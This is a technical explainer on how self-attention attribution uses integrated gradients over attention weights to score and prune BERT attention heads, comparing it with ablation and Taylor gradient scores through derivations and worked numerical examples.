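# Integrated gradients over attention weights for scoring and pruning attention heads

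## Attention heads, pruning and gradient scores

Self-attention attribution (AttAttr) measures how much each part of a transformer's attention mechanism contributes to a prediction. A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and attention moves information from one token to another. Each layer contains several attention heads that do this in parallel, and a trained model often still works after many of them are removed. In *Self-Attention Attribution*, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020) proposed scoring the heads by scaling their attention weights up from zero and adding up the gradient of the prediction along the way. An earlier, simpler score uses the gradient at a single point.

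### What a head computes

Suppose the input has $n$ tokens. Each token enters a layer as a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and, in later layers, its context. Stack these vectors as the rows of a matrix $X$. Head $h$ multiplies $X$ by three learned matrices, which gives every token a query vector, a key vector and a value vector, stacked in turn as $Q_h$, $K_h$ and $V_h$. It then computes

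$$A_h = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_h K_h^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad H_h = A_h V_h,$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Entry $(i,j)$ of $Q_h K_h^{\top}$ is large when the query of token $i$ lines up with the key of token $j$. The softmax function turns each row of these raw numbers into positive weights that sum to one.

The matrix $A_h$ is the head's attention map. It has one row and one column per token, and row $i$ gives the weight of each token, including token $i$ itself, in the head's output for token $i$. That output is the weighted average of the value vectors. For example, with three tokens and a row of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the output is $0.7v_1 + 0.2v_2 + 0.1v_3$. The learned matrices stay fixed after training, but the queries and keys depend on the text, so each input produces a new attention map.

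The layer concatenates the outputs of its heads and multiplies the result by an output matrix. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) note in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* that this is the same as multiplying each head's output by its own slice of the matrix and adding up the results. Removing a head therefore deletes one term from the sum.

The layer then adds this sum to its input vectors, an operation called a residual connection. If a head outputs zero, the tokens' vectors still pass to the next step, without that head's contribution. A small feed-forward network follows, with its own residual connection, and its nonlinearity lets the contributions of different heads interact.

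Hao and colleagues ran their experiments on BERT-base, the smaller standard version of Google's text-encoding model BERT. It has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all, and its token vectors have 768 entries, so each head's value vectors have 64. BERT puts a special token, CLS, at the start of every input and another, SEP, at the end and between paired sentences. To adapt BERT to a classification task, researchers add a small classifier whose only input is the CLS vector from the last layer, then train the whole model on labelled examples (fine-tuning). In the twelfth layer, therefore, only the CLS row of each attention map can affect the answer, while in earlier layers any row can affect it through the later layers.

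### Why anyone scores heads

One reason to score attention heads is to prune the model, which means removing parts of the trained network to make it smaller and faster. The other is to learn which heads a prediction depends on. This helps explain how the model works, and is worth knowing even when size and speed don't matter.

Researchers have pruned neural networks since the early 1990s, but pruning attention heads dates from 2019, when Michel and colleagues removed heads one at a time from an English-to-French translation model. Only 8 of the 96 self-attention heads in its encoder made a statistically significant difference to translation quality when removed, and removing half of those improved the translations. They also fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. They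 could reduce any single layer of this model to its best head without a significant loss of accuracy. When they pruned all layers together, they could remove about 40% of the heads without a noticeable effect, but accuracy fell sharply beyond that.

In *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers*, Livertovsky, Somin and Singer (2026) pruned further, keeping 19.4% of BERT-base's heads (roughly 28 of 144). The pruned model reached 81.8% on MNLI, compared with 84.2% for the full model. They clustered heads whose attention maps behaved alike, kept one representative of each cluster, and then trained the pruned model for three more epochs (passes through the training data). Their result is hard to compare with the 2019 one because Michel and colleagues did no retraining.

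Pruning heads shrinks a model less than the head counts suggest. Guo and Sheridan (2026), in *Greedy-Gnorm*, pruned BERT to about a fifth of its heads on a financial sentiment task. Accuracy fell from 96.82% to 90.08%, and the model shrank from 390 to 302 megabytes. Each BERT-base head has 196,800 parameters, so all 144 have about 28 million, a little over a quarter of the 102 million in that model. Most of the rest are in the embeddings and feed-forward networks, which head pruning does not change.

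The speed gain depends on how one removes the heads. Michel and colleagues cut half of BERT's heads out of the network and measured 17.5% more examples per second when the model processed 16 or 64 at a time, but only 2 to 3% more with one or four. In *Magnitude Profile Pruning*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) instead set the weights of half the heads to zero, in models of up to 8 billion parameters. The results ranged from a small slowdown to a 3.5% speed-up, because standard software still multiplies by the zeros. Dewage and colleagues estimate that pruning half the heads removes between 7 and 16% of a model's parameters. By these figures, head pruning alone is a modest form of compression, and the second motive for scoring heads may be the better one.

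### Ablation, and a gradient in its place

The most direct way to learn what a head does for a prediction is to ablate it, which means setting its output to zero, running the model again, and measuring what changes. Michel and colleagues write this with a gate $\xi_h$ that multiplies the output of head $h$, where a value of 1 leaves the head unchanged and 0 removes it.

In *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026) use ablation to score the attention heads in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They switch off each head in turn on a few hundred reasoning problems and record the average rise in the loss, which grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer. In both models, fewer than 20% of the heads get high scores. These heads are mostly in layers 11 to 14 and at the two ends of the network in Llama-3,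 but are concentrated in the first few layers in Mistral.

But ablation takes a lot of compute, because it needs a separate run of the model for every head on every example. Removing heads one at a time takes 144 runs per example for BERT-base and 1,024 for Llama-3-8B. Testing every combination of heads is infeasible, since BERT-base has $2^{144}$ possible sets.

The cheaper route starts from the observation that the gate need not be 0 or 1. Treat $\xi_h$ as a continuous quantity and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ becomes a smooth function of it, with a slope at the model's actual state, $\xi_h = 1$. Follow that slope in a straight line down to zero and you get an estimate of the loss after removal:

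$$\mathcal{L}(\xi_h = 0) \approx \mathcal{L}(\xi_h = 1) - \left.\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi_h}\right|_{\xi_h = 1}.$$

If the loss on some example is 0.30 and the slope is −0.05, the estimate for the model without the head is 0.35. This is a first-order Taylor expansion, hence the name Taylor score for the importance measure that Michel and colleagues built on it. In the notation of Hao and colleagues it reads

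$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| A_h^{\top} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial A_h} \right|,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over examples $x$. The absolute value sits inside the average so that a head which lowers the loss on one example and raises it on another does not come out as unimportant. Michel and colleagues found this detail crucial.

The original formula uses the head's output where Hao and colleagues use the attention map. The two versions agree if the product means multiplying matching entries and summing the results. The output $A_h V_h$ is linear in $A_h$, so with the values held fixed, multiplying the whole attention map by $\xi_h$ has the same effect as multiplying the output by $\xi_h$, and the slope is the same. Gating a head is therefore equivalent to scaling all its attention weights by a common factor, which AttAttr also does.

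A single backward pass is enough to score all heads. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients in neural networks, works back from the loss through the layers and computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every intermediate quantity, including each head's output. The forward pass has already produced the outputs themselves, so each head needs only one more multiplication and sum, which adds negligible computation. Ablation needs 144 runs of BERT-base per example, while the Taylor score needs one forward and one backward pass, about as much computation as a training step.

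In experiments by Michel and colleagues, the gradient score also ranked heads better than individual ablation did, even though ablation directly measures the effect that the gradient only estimates. Both methods score each head with all the others in place, so that does not explain the difference. A likelier reason is that they ranked the ablated heads by the change in translation score or accuracy. Accuracy changes only when a prediction flips, so for most heads it barely changes, and the order among those heads must be close to noise. The gradient of the loss also reflects small shifts in probability.

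Both kinds of score become outdated as pruning proceeds. Guo and Sheridan show that removing one BERT head changes the gradients in other layers. They score heads with a different gradient measure, taken over each head's weight matrices, and recompute the scores after every removal, which requires another round of backward passes.

### Large weights with small effects

Skipping gradients and scoring heads by the size of their attention weights would be simpler still, but it ignores the value vectors. Token $i$ receives $A_{ij}v_j$ from token $j$, so even a large weight contributes almost nothing if $v_j$ is tiny. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) mentions the limiting case of a head that puts a weight of one on a token whose value vector is zero, and therefore outputs zero.

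Something close to this case is common in practice. Softmax forces every row of attention weights to sum to one, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even when no token in the text is relevant to it. Many heads in large language models then place most of their weight on a token with little content of its own, usually the first in the sequence, which researchers call an attention sink. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, measured each head's average weight on the beginning-of-sequence token and then ablated the heads one by one in Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Removing the heads with the highest averages barely changed accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The heads whose removal did cause damage were among those with low averages.

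However, heads that put similar weight on sinks can have opposite effects on performance. In *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026) repeated the head-removal experiment on Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that takes in video, audio and text. Two of its heads had similar sink scores, 0.76 and 0.78, but removing the first improved the overall benchmark result by 1.36%, while removing the second worsened it by 3.91%. The sink's value vectors are small in this model but structured, and because nearly every token draws on them, they add a shared bias to the whole layer. The attention weights don't show whether that bias is useful.

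Even a large output from a head can have little effect on the prediction if other heads cancel it or if the rest of the network hardly responds to its direction. Hao and colleagues give an example in which BERT correctly labels a pair of sentences as a contradiction. One head has large weights between SEP and the other tokens, but those connections contribute little to the prediction by AttAttr's measure. Most of the credit goes to the connections between "don't" in the first sentence and "I know" in the second.

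A gradient takes care of both halves of the problem. Write $g_i$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output at token $i$. Then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{ij}} = g_i \cdot v_j ,$$

and this is zero if the value vector is zero, and also if the loss does not respond to the direction in which the value vector points. Multiplied by the weight $A_{ij}$ and summed over all pairs of tokens, it gives the slope at the gate again. The Taylor score therefore already contains everything that the attention map leaves out, at least for small changes.

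The slope describes the effect of moving a head's gate from 1 to 0.99, but the Taylor score extrapolates it all the way to 0, where the head is removed. This often works well enough. Dewage and colleagues compared five ways of choosing heads across fifteen combinations of model and pruning level, and a score similar to the Taylor score (each weight times its gradient, summed per head) came first in eight. But the same score failed badly on RoBERTa-large, a larger model related to BERT. With half the heads removed, the model's pseudo-perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts hidden words, was 13,485, against 42 for the best alternative. That result comes from a single random seed and does not show why the score failed.

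Sheth and colleagues state that a small gradient does not guarantee that a head is redundant. The loss may be flat around the model's actual state, $\xi_h = 1$, but steep somewhere between there and $\xi_h = 0$ (saturation). A score that uses only the gradient at $\xi_h = 1$ would then rank the head near the bottom and mark it for early removal, even if the head matters. Detecting such heads requires a different measure.

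## How integrated gradients are computed on an attention map

Integrated gradients replaces the slope at one point with the average slope over a range. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method to divide a network's prediction among its input features, such as the pixels of an image. Hao and colleagues applied the same formula to attention weights.

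### The general formula

Take a function $F$ of $n$ numbers, its actual input $x$, and a baseline $x'$, which is a reference input that stands for the absence of any signal (for images, a black picture). Draw a straight line between them and let $\alpha$ run from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The attribution of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

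The integral is the average slope of $F$ in feature $i$ along the line, and the factor in front is the total change in that feature. The same formula is known in economics as Aumann–Shapley cost sharing, a 1974 rule for dividing a project's cost among the people it serves.

Sundararajan and colleagues motivate the averaging with a network of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU returns its argument if positive and zero otherwise. It rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a score based on it is also zero, although $f$ would fall from 1 to 0 if $x$ went back to 0. Between 0 and 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in $f$.

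That the attribution equals the change in $f$ is no accident of the example. For any number of features, the attributions sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. To prove it, write $\varphi(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ for the output at each point on the line. By the chain rule,

$$\varphi'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

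Integrate both sides from 0 to 1. The right-hand side becomes the sum of the attributions. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left-hand side is $\varphi(1) - \varphi(0)$, so

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

The proof needs $F$ to be smooth enough along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues require it to be continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere, which covers networks built from ReLUs. This is not quite enough, because the line might run along points where the gradient does not exist. For example, $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has no gradient where $x_1 = x_2$, which is true of every point on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, show that attributions for networks with ReLU and max functions coincide with those for smooth approximations of those networks.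 The problem hardly arises for BERT, because its activation function (GELU), softmax and normalisation steps are all smooth.

By completeness, any smooth path from the baseline to the input gives attributions with the same total, but different paths may divide it differently among the features. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), $x_1$ is always the smaller number on the straight line, so integrated gradients gives it the full credit of 1 and gives $x_2$ nothing. Shapley–Shubik, a method from economics, switches the features on one at a time in every possible order and averages the results, which gives each feature a half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one of these answers is "somewhat subjective".

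Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight line mainly on the basis of symmetry. If swapping two features never changes $F$, and the two have equal values, they should get equal attributions. They claimed that no other path guarantees this, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that later work found counterexamples to the paper's uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn then prove, from each of four other sets of axioms, that integrated gradients is unique within a class of attribution methods. One set consists of completeness, linearity (the attributions for a weighted sum of two functions are the weighted sum of their attributions), a rule that irrelevant features get zero, and an axiom that combines symmetry with monotonicity. These proofs justify choosing integrated gradients only for someone who accepts one of these sets of axioms.

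### Attention weights as the input

AttAttr treats the attention weights of one layer as the input. Put the attention maps of all its heads together as $A = [A_1, \dots, A_{|h|}]$, where $|h|$ is the number of heads, and write $F(A)$ for the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The baseline is a weight of zero everywhere, so the distance that each weight travels is the weight itself, and the formula becomes

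$$\mathrm{Attr}_h(A) = A_h \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A_h}\, d\alpha ,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying matching entries. The result is the attribution map of head $h$, a matrix of the same shape as its attention map, with one score for every pair of tokens. Attention weights are never negative, but the scores can be. A negative score marks a connection that, averaged over the path, lowers the probability of the correct label.

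Inside the integral, $\alpha$ multiplies the whole of $A$, so the attention weights of all the layer's heads increase from zero together, along a joint path. At $\alpha = 0.4$, the gradient for one head is computed with all twelve heads at 40% of their actual weights.

The layers below the chosen layer do not depend on $A$, so the chosen layer's input vectors and value vectors are the same at every point on the path. The layers above receive different vectors at each point and compute new queries, keys and attention maps from them. The gradient does not continue back through the softmax that produced the attention weights, so each weight is an independent variable that can rise without any other weight in its row falling.

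Completeness now holds for each layer separately:

$$\sum_h \sum_{i,j} \mathrm{Attr}_h(A)_{ij} = F(A) - F(0).$$

Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, and this falls to 0.60 when all the attention weights in layer 5 are set to zero. The attribution maps of layer 5 then sum to 0.35. They do not account for the remaining 0.60, which the model reaches without any attention in that layer. The totals of the twelve layers have no particular sum, because the path for each layer leaves attention active in the other eleven. Scores of 0.02 in layer 3 and layer 9 are both changes in probability, but they are shares of different totals.

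Attributing to internal weights instead of inputs also gives up implementation invariance, a property Sundararajan and colleagues wanted. It requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions. Attributions to the input meet this requirement, but attributions to attention weights may not, because two networks can give the same outputs for every text and still have different attention maps. For example, if one head is replaced with two copies of itself, each with half the original output, the model's predictions don't change, but each copy gets half of the original head's attribution. An attribution map therefore describes how a particular network divides computation among its heads, which is what matters for pruning. A head can also score low because other heads do part of the same computation.

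### The procedure for one layer

A computer cannot evaluate the integral exactly, so Hao and colleagues replace it with a sum over $m$ equally spaced points:

$$\widetilde{\mathrm{Attr}}_h(A) = \frac{A_h}{m} \odot \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\!\left(\tfrac{k}{m}A\right)}{\partial A_h}.$$

They use $m = 20$, so the points are at 5%, 10% and so on up to 100% of the actual weights. The computation for one example and one layer goes as follows.

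1. Run the model on the example as usual. At the chosen layer, record the input vectors, the value vectors and the attention maps of all heads.
2. Multiply all of these attention maps by $k/m$, starting with $k = 1$.
3. Compute the head outputs from the scaled maps and the recorded value vectors. Add the recorded input vectors through the residual connection, finish the layer, run all the layers above it and the classifier, and read off the probability of the correct label.
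4. Backpropagate from this probability down to the scaled attention maps. This gives every head a matrix of gradients, one for each pair of tokens.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the remaining values of $k$, and average the $m$ gradient matrices of each head.
6. Multiply each average, entry by entry, by the head's actual attention map.

Computing the full set of scores for BERT-base takes twelve such rounds, one for each layer. The points on a path are independent, so a program can process many of them in one batch. The example commands for the released code use four batches of size 16. If each batch holds 16 points on the path, that makes 64 points, about three times as many as in the paper.

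Completeness also makes it possible to check the numerical integration. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend comparing the sum of the attributions with the actual difference in output, and adding more points if the two do not roughly agree. In their experience, 20 to 300 points bring the sum within 5%. Hao and colleagues use 20, the low end of that range. The check only catches errors in the integral, though. Attributions may add up to the right total and still poorly predict the effect of removing a head.

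### An example with two connections

Suppose a model has only two attention weights, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and its output (an arbitrary score here, not a probability) is

$$F = 3a_1 + 2a_1a_2 .$$

The first connection affects $F$ on its own, while the second matters only in combination with the first, as when one head copies information to a token and another head reads it there. If the actual weights are $a_1 = 0.5$ and $a_2 = 0.8$, the first term is 1.5 and the second is 0.8, so $F = 2.3$. When both weights are zero, $F = 0$.

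The slopes are $3 + 2a_2$ for the first weight and $2a_1$ for the second. On the path, the weights are $0.5\alpha$ and $0.8\alpha$, so the slopes become $3 + 1.6\alpha$ and $\alpha$. Their averages between $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$ are 3.8 and 0.5. Multiplying by the weights gives attributions of $0.5 \times 3.8 = 1.9$ and $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$, which sum to 2.3 as completeness requires.

The gradient at the actual state gives different numbers. The slopes there are 4.6 and 1, and multiplying them by the weights gives 2.3 and 0.8.

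| Measure | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, exact | 1.9 | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| Integrated gradients, sum over 20 points | 1.92 | 0.42 | 2.34 |
| Gradient times weight at the actual state | 2.3 | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| Fall in $F$ when this weight alone goes to zero | 2.3 | 0.8 | 3.1 |

Gradient times weight sums to 3.1, which is 0.8 too much, because it counts the interaction once for each connection. Integrated gradients counts it once in total and gives each connection half of the 0.8. But as the last row shows, gradient times weight exactly predicts the effect of removing either connection while keeping the other. Removing $a_1$ also removes the interaction, so the output falls by 2.3, whereas integrated gradients assigns $a_1$ only 1.9. In this example, gradient times weight is better for predicting the effect of a single removal, and integrated gradients is better for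 dividing up the effect of the whole layer.

The equal split holds for any term that multiplies $K$ different weights together. Multiplying the term's gradient with respect to any one weight by that weight gives back the whole term, so gradient times weight, summed over the weights, counts the term $K$ times. At a point $\alpha$ on the path, the gradient is $\alpha^{K-1}$ times its value at the end of the path. The average of $\alpha^{K-1}$ between 0 and 1 is $1/K$, so integrated gradients give each weight $1/K$ of the term. For example, an interaction among four connections is counted once in total by integrated gradients, but four times by gradient times weight at the end of the path.

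This rule covers cases where each connection makes the others more useful or more harmful. Real networks also have the opposite case, as in the flat function above, where the gradient at the actual state underestimates the connections' effect instead of overestimating it.

The sum over 20 points is slightly too high because each point represents the stretch of path just below it, where the slopes in this example are smaller. The average of $\alpha$ over the points is 0.525 instead of 0.5. For a smooth function, the error in the total is close to $(\varphi'(1) - \varphi'(0))/(2m)$, where $\varphi'(0)$ and $\varphi'(1)$ are the slopes at the start and end of the path. Here the slopes are 1.5 and 3.1, so the error is about $(3.1 - 1.5)/40 = 0.04$. If the output flattens towards the end of the path, the difference in slopes is negative and the sum is too low.

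Some rules place the points better. Captum's *Layer Attribution* documentation page lists Gauss–Legendre quadrature as the attribution library's default. This rule chooses the positions and weights of the points to integrate polynomials exactly. In this example, it would need only one point, at $\alpha = 0.5$, to get 1.9 and 0.4. With one point, the sum of Hao and colleagues would use only $\alpha = 1$ and would equal gradient times weight.

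### From token pairs to head gates

An attribution map has a score for every pair of tokens, but pruning requires a single number for each head. Adding up the map gives one, and this sum has a simple meaning in terms of head gates. Gating a head is the same as scaling its attention map, so write the probability of the correct label as a function of all the gates in the layer:

$$G(\xi_1, \dots, \xi_{|h|}) = F(\xi_1A_1, \dots, \xi_{|h|}A_{|h|}).$$

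When all the gates stand at $\alpha$, the layer is at the point $\alpha A$ on the joint path. By the chain rule, the slope of $G$ in one of the gates is

$$\left.\frac{\partial G}{\partial \xi_h}\right|_{\xi = (\alpha, \dots, \alpha)} = \sum_{i,j} A_{h,ij}\,\frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A_{h,ij}} .$$

Now integrate over $\alpha$. The right-hand side becomes the sum of the attribution map, so

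$$\sum_{i,j} \mathrm{Attr}_h(A)_{ij} = \int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial G}{\partial \xi_h}\right|_{\xi = (\alpha, \dots, \alpha)} d\alpha .$$

The integral on the right is the integrated gradient of the gate, from a baseline of 0 to its actual value of 1. If only the total for each head is needed, it is therefore enough to put one gate on each head and integrate the gradients with respect to twelve gates per layer. The scores for individual token pairs show how that total is divided within the head.

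The two-connection example confirms this. If each weight belongs to a different head, then $G = 1.5\xi_1 + 0.8\xi_1\xi_2$. With both gates at $\alpha$, the slopes with respect to $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ are $1.5 + 0.8\alpha$ and $0.8\alpha$, which average 1.9 and 0.4 as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. At $\alpha = 1$ the slopes are 2.3 and 0.8, which match gradient times weight.

The Taylor score of Michel and colleagues is a single-point score because it uses only the slope at $\alpha = 1$, the last point of the path. If the loss $\mathcal{L}$ replaces the probability $F$, the integrand at $\alpha = 1$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the gate at the model's actual state. The Taylor score is the absolute value of this slope, averaged over examples.

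The change from probability to loss matters when one averages over examples. For a classifier the usual loss is $\mathcal{L} = -\ln F$, so

$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \frac{1}{F}\left|\frac{\partial F}{\partial \xi_h}\right| .$$

On a single example, both versions rank the heads in the same order. Over many examples, the loss gives more weight to examples the model does badly on. For the same slope in probability, an example where the correct label has a probability of 0.1 counts ten times as much as one where that probability is close to 1. Two rankings of heads can therefore differ even if the path makes no difference.

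Hao and colleagues score a head for pruning by the largest entry in its attribution map, averaged over examples, rather than by the sum of the entries. The link to gates does not hold for this maximum. A head with one strong connection can outrank a head whose many small contributions add up to more, and negative entries do not lower a head's score.

### Why a large weight can get a small score

The formula also shows how AttAttr can give almost no credit to a large attention weight. Write $g_i(\alpha)$ for the gradient of $F$ with respect to the head's output at token $i$, at the point $\alpha$ on the path. The slope in a single attention weight is again $g_i(\alpha) \cdot v_j$, and the value vectors do not change along the path, so they can come out of the integral:

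$$\mathrm{Attr}_h(A)_{ij} = A_{h,ij}\,\big(\bar g_i \cdot v_j\big), \qquad \bar g_i = \int_0^1 g_i(\alpha)\, d\alpha .$$

AttAttr therefore differs from gradient times weight only in using the average gradient $\bar g_i$ instead of the gradient at the end of the path. In BERT's last layer, only the CLS row of each attribution map can have non-zero scores.

Hao and colleagues show a head in which the connections with SEP have large weights but small scores. By the formula, the product $\bar g_i \cdot v_j$ must be close to zero for these pairs. Either the value vectors are small, or the prediction responds little to the direction in which they point, or the response changes sign along the path and cancels out. The two maps do not show which of these happens. They also come from a single head on a single pair of sentences, and Hao and colleagues judge the attribution map better because its connections,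 between "don't" and "I know", make more sense as an explanation of a contradiction. A model could reach the right answer in a way that makes no sense to a reader, and a correct attribution map would then look wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues had a related problem, and turned to axioms because they could not find an empirical test that separated an attribution method's mistakes from the model's.

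A tutorial from Captum has a similar finding for a BERT model that answers questions about a short text. The attention maps in its last layer have large weights on SEP and along the diagonal, where tokens attend to themselves, but the attribution maps do not show either pattern. However, the tutorial integrates along a different path. It leaves the attention weights alone and changes the word embeddings at the model's input, starting from a text in which padding tokens replace all the words but CLS and SEP stay in place. Its method, layer conductance, gives credit to an internal quantity only for changing along the way:

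$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial A_{h,ij}}\,\frac{dA_{h,ij}}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha .$$

If a head puts as much weight on SEP for padding as for the real text, the second factor is zero and so is the score, even if the prediction depends heavily on that weight. The tutorial is therefore only weak evidence that attention to SEP is unimportant. AttAttr avoids this problem because it moves every weight from zero to its actual value.

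## What zero attention means as a starting point

By completeness, AttAttr's scores sum to the difference between the model's actual output and its output at the baseline, so they depend on the choice of baseline. Hao and colleagues use attention weights of zero, which they describe as a state in which tokens do not attend to each other in the layer, but no text can put BERT in this state.

### Attention maps that no text produces

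Softmax makes every row of an attention map sum to one, but at a point $\alpha$ on the path the rows sum to $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.4$, a row of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 becomes 0.28, 0.08 and 0.04. No combination of queries and keys gives these weights, so the model can produce only the end of the path by itself. BERT's training includes some rows that don't sum to one, because it randomly sets a tenth of the attention weights to zero and scales up the rest. But these sums vary around one, and training never includes a whole layer at a tenth of its usual strength.

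Sundararajan and colleagues accept a similar problem in text models, where they use an all-zero embedding as the baseline although no word has that embedding. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so zero is the limiting case of an unimportant word. The same argument works for a single attention weight, because softmax gives an irrelevant token a weight close to zero. It doesn't work for a whole row of weights, because the row still sums to one when the head has nothing relevant to attend to. The head then often puts most of its weight on an attention sink, a token that contributes almost nothing to the head's output. Later layers therefore often receive almost nothing from an individual head, but probably seldom receive so little from all twelve heads of a layer at once.

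Unnatural states matter because their gradients count as much in the integral as those of natural states. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) describes a case where gradients from unnatural states dominate the integral, when integrated gradients is applied to a language model's input embeddings from a null baseline. Near the baseline, the gradients are large and reflect artefacts of the network, mainly attention sinks, more than the meaning of the text. The resulting attributions are too high for early tokens and obscure "Columbia", the word that matters most for the prediction.

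AttAttr's path is less extreme because it scales the attention of one layer and leaves the token vectors that enter the layer at full size. This avoids at least one source of large gradients. Transformers repeatedly apply layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector to a standard size. Multiplying the whole vector by a small $\alpha$ therefore makes the gradient with respect to it about $1/\alpha$ times larger, so scaling embeddings towards zero can produce very large gradients. Scaling only the attention output does not shrink the whole vector. Comparing the gradients at the 20 points can show whether AttAttr has a similar problem. If the first few points supply most of a head's score, the score mainly reflects a network far from its normal state.

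### What the model still computes

In BERT, the token vectors after a layer's attention step are

$$U(\alpha) = \mathrm{LN}\Big(X + b + \alpha\sum_h A_hV_hW_h\Big),$$

where $X$ contains the layer's input vectors, $W_h$ is head $h$'s slice of the output matrix, $b$ is a learned bias that the layer adds to every token, and LN is layer normalisation. At $\alpha = 0$, only $\mathrm{LN}(X + b)$ remains. Each token keeps its own vector through the residual connection, and the feed-forward network processes it as usual, but no information moves between tokens in this layer. The other eleven layers keep their attention.

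The output at the baseline, $F(0)$, can therefore already be close to the output with full attention. If the twelfth layer has no attention, the CLS vector has still gathered information from the text in the eleven earlier layers, and the classifier may do well with that. If the first layer has no attention, the tokens enter the second layer without context but can still exchange information in the remaining eleven layers.

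The zero baseline also removes a fixed bias vector $\beta_h$, which BERT adds to every value vector of head $h$ and which has little to do with where the head attends. Because each row of attention weights sums to one, the head passes this bias on in full to every token, whatever the text or attention map. At AttAttr's baseline the row sums are zero, so the bias disappears and its effect becomes part of the attribution map. With $\bar g_i$ again the average gradient with respect to the head's output at token $i$, the bias adds $A_{h,ij}(\bar g_i \cdot \beta_h)$ to the score of each pair, and these terms sum to $\bar g_i \cdot \beta_h$ over a row. If a head has 90% of its weight on SEP, SEP gets 90% of this credit, although the head would have passed on the same bias with its weight on any other token.

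### Scaling one head or the whole layer

AttAttr scales all the heads of a layer along a joint path. One could instead scale a single head from zero and keep the others at their actual attention maps. *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks* (2020) describes the method in this way, as simulating the pruning of one specific head. On this single-head path, completeness gives

$$\sum_{i,j}\mathrm{Attr}^{\mathrm{single}}_h(A)_{ij} = F(A_1,\dots,A_h,\dots,A_{|h|}) - F(A_1,\dots,0,\dots,A_{|h|}).$$

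With zero attention as the starting point, a head's integrated gradients sum to the effect of ablating the head. One extra forward pass without the head gives exactly the same total, so integrating along the path wastes computation if only the total is needed. The integration is useful only for dividing the ablation effect among pairs of tokens.

The joint path divides a different quantity, the effect of removing the attention of the whole layer, among its heads. This is the Aumann–Shapley division, applied to heads. A small example shows how the two can disagree. Suppose a layer has three heads, and the probability of the correct label depends on their gates as

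$$G = 0.1 + 0.3\,\xi_1 + 0.5\,\xi_2\xi_3 .$$

Head 1 is useful on its own, while heads 2 and 3 are useful only together. The probability is 0.9 with all heads in place and 0.1 with none.

| Sum of the attribution map | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-head path (ablation effect) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.30 |
| Joint path | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

The single-head scores are the better guide for removing one head with the least damage. They rank head 1 lowest, and removing it does 0.3 damage. For removing two heads, the joint scores are better. They rank heads 2 and 3 lowest, and removing both does 0.5 damage, whereas removing head 1 with either of the others does the full 0.8. Other functions could reverse this advantage, because a score for each head cannot describe the effect of every combination, so the example shows only that the ranking depends on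 the path.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes integrated gradients as an extension of Shapley values from discrete to continuous variables. Shapley values average over every order of switching the heads on, so for the twelve heads of a BERT layer they need the output for all $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ combinations. On the joint path, all heads become stronger together, and 20 points are enough for an approximation. When the output is a sum of products of different gates, as in the example, both methods give the same scores. In BERT they can differ, because the effect of a half-strength head on normalisation and the softmaxes of later layers cannot be determined from its effects when fully on and off.

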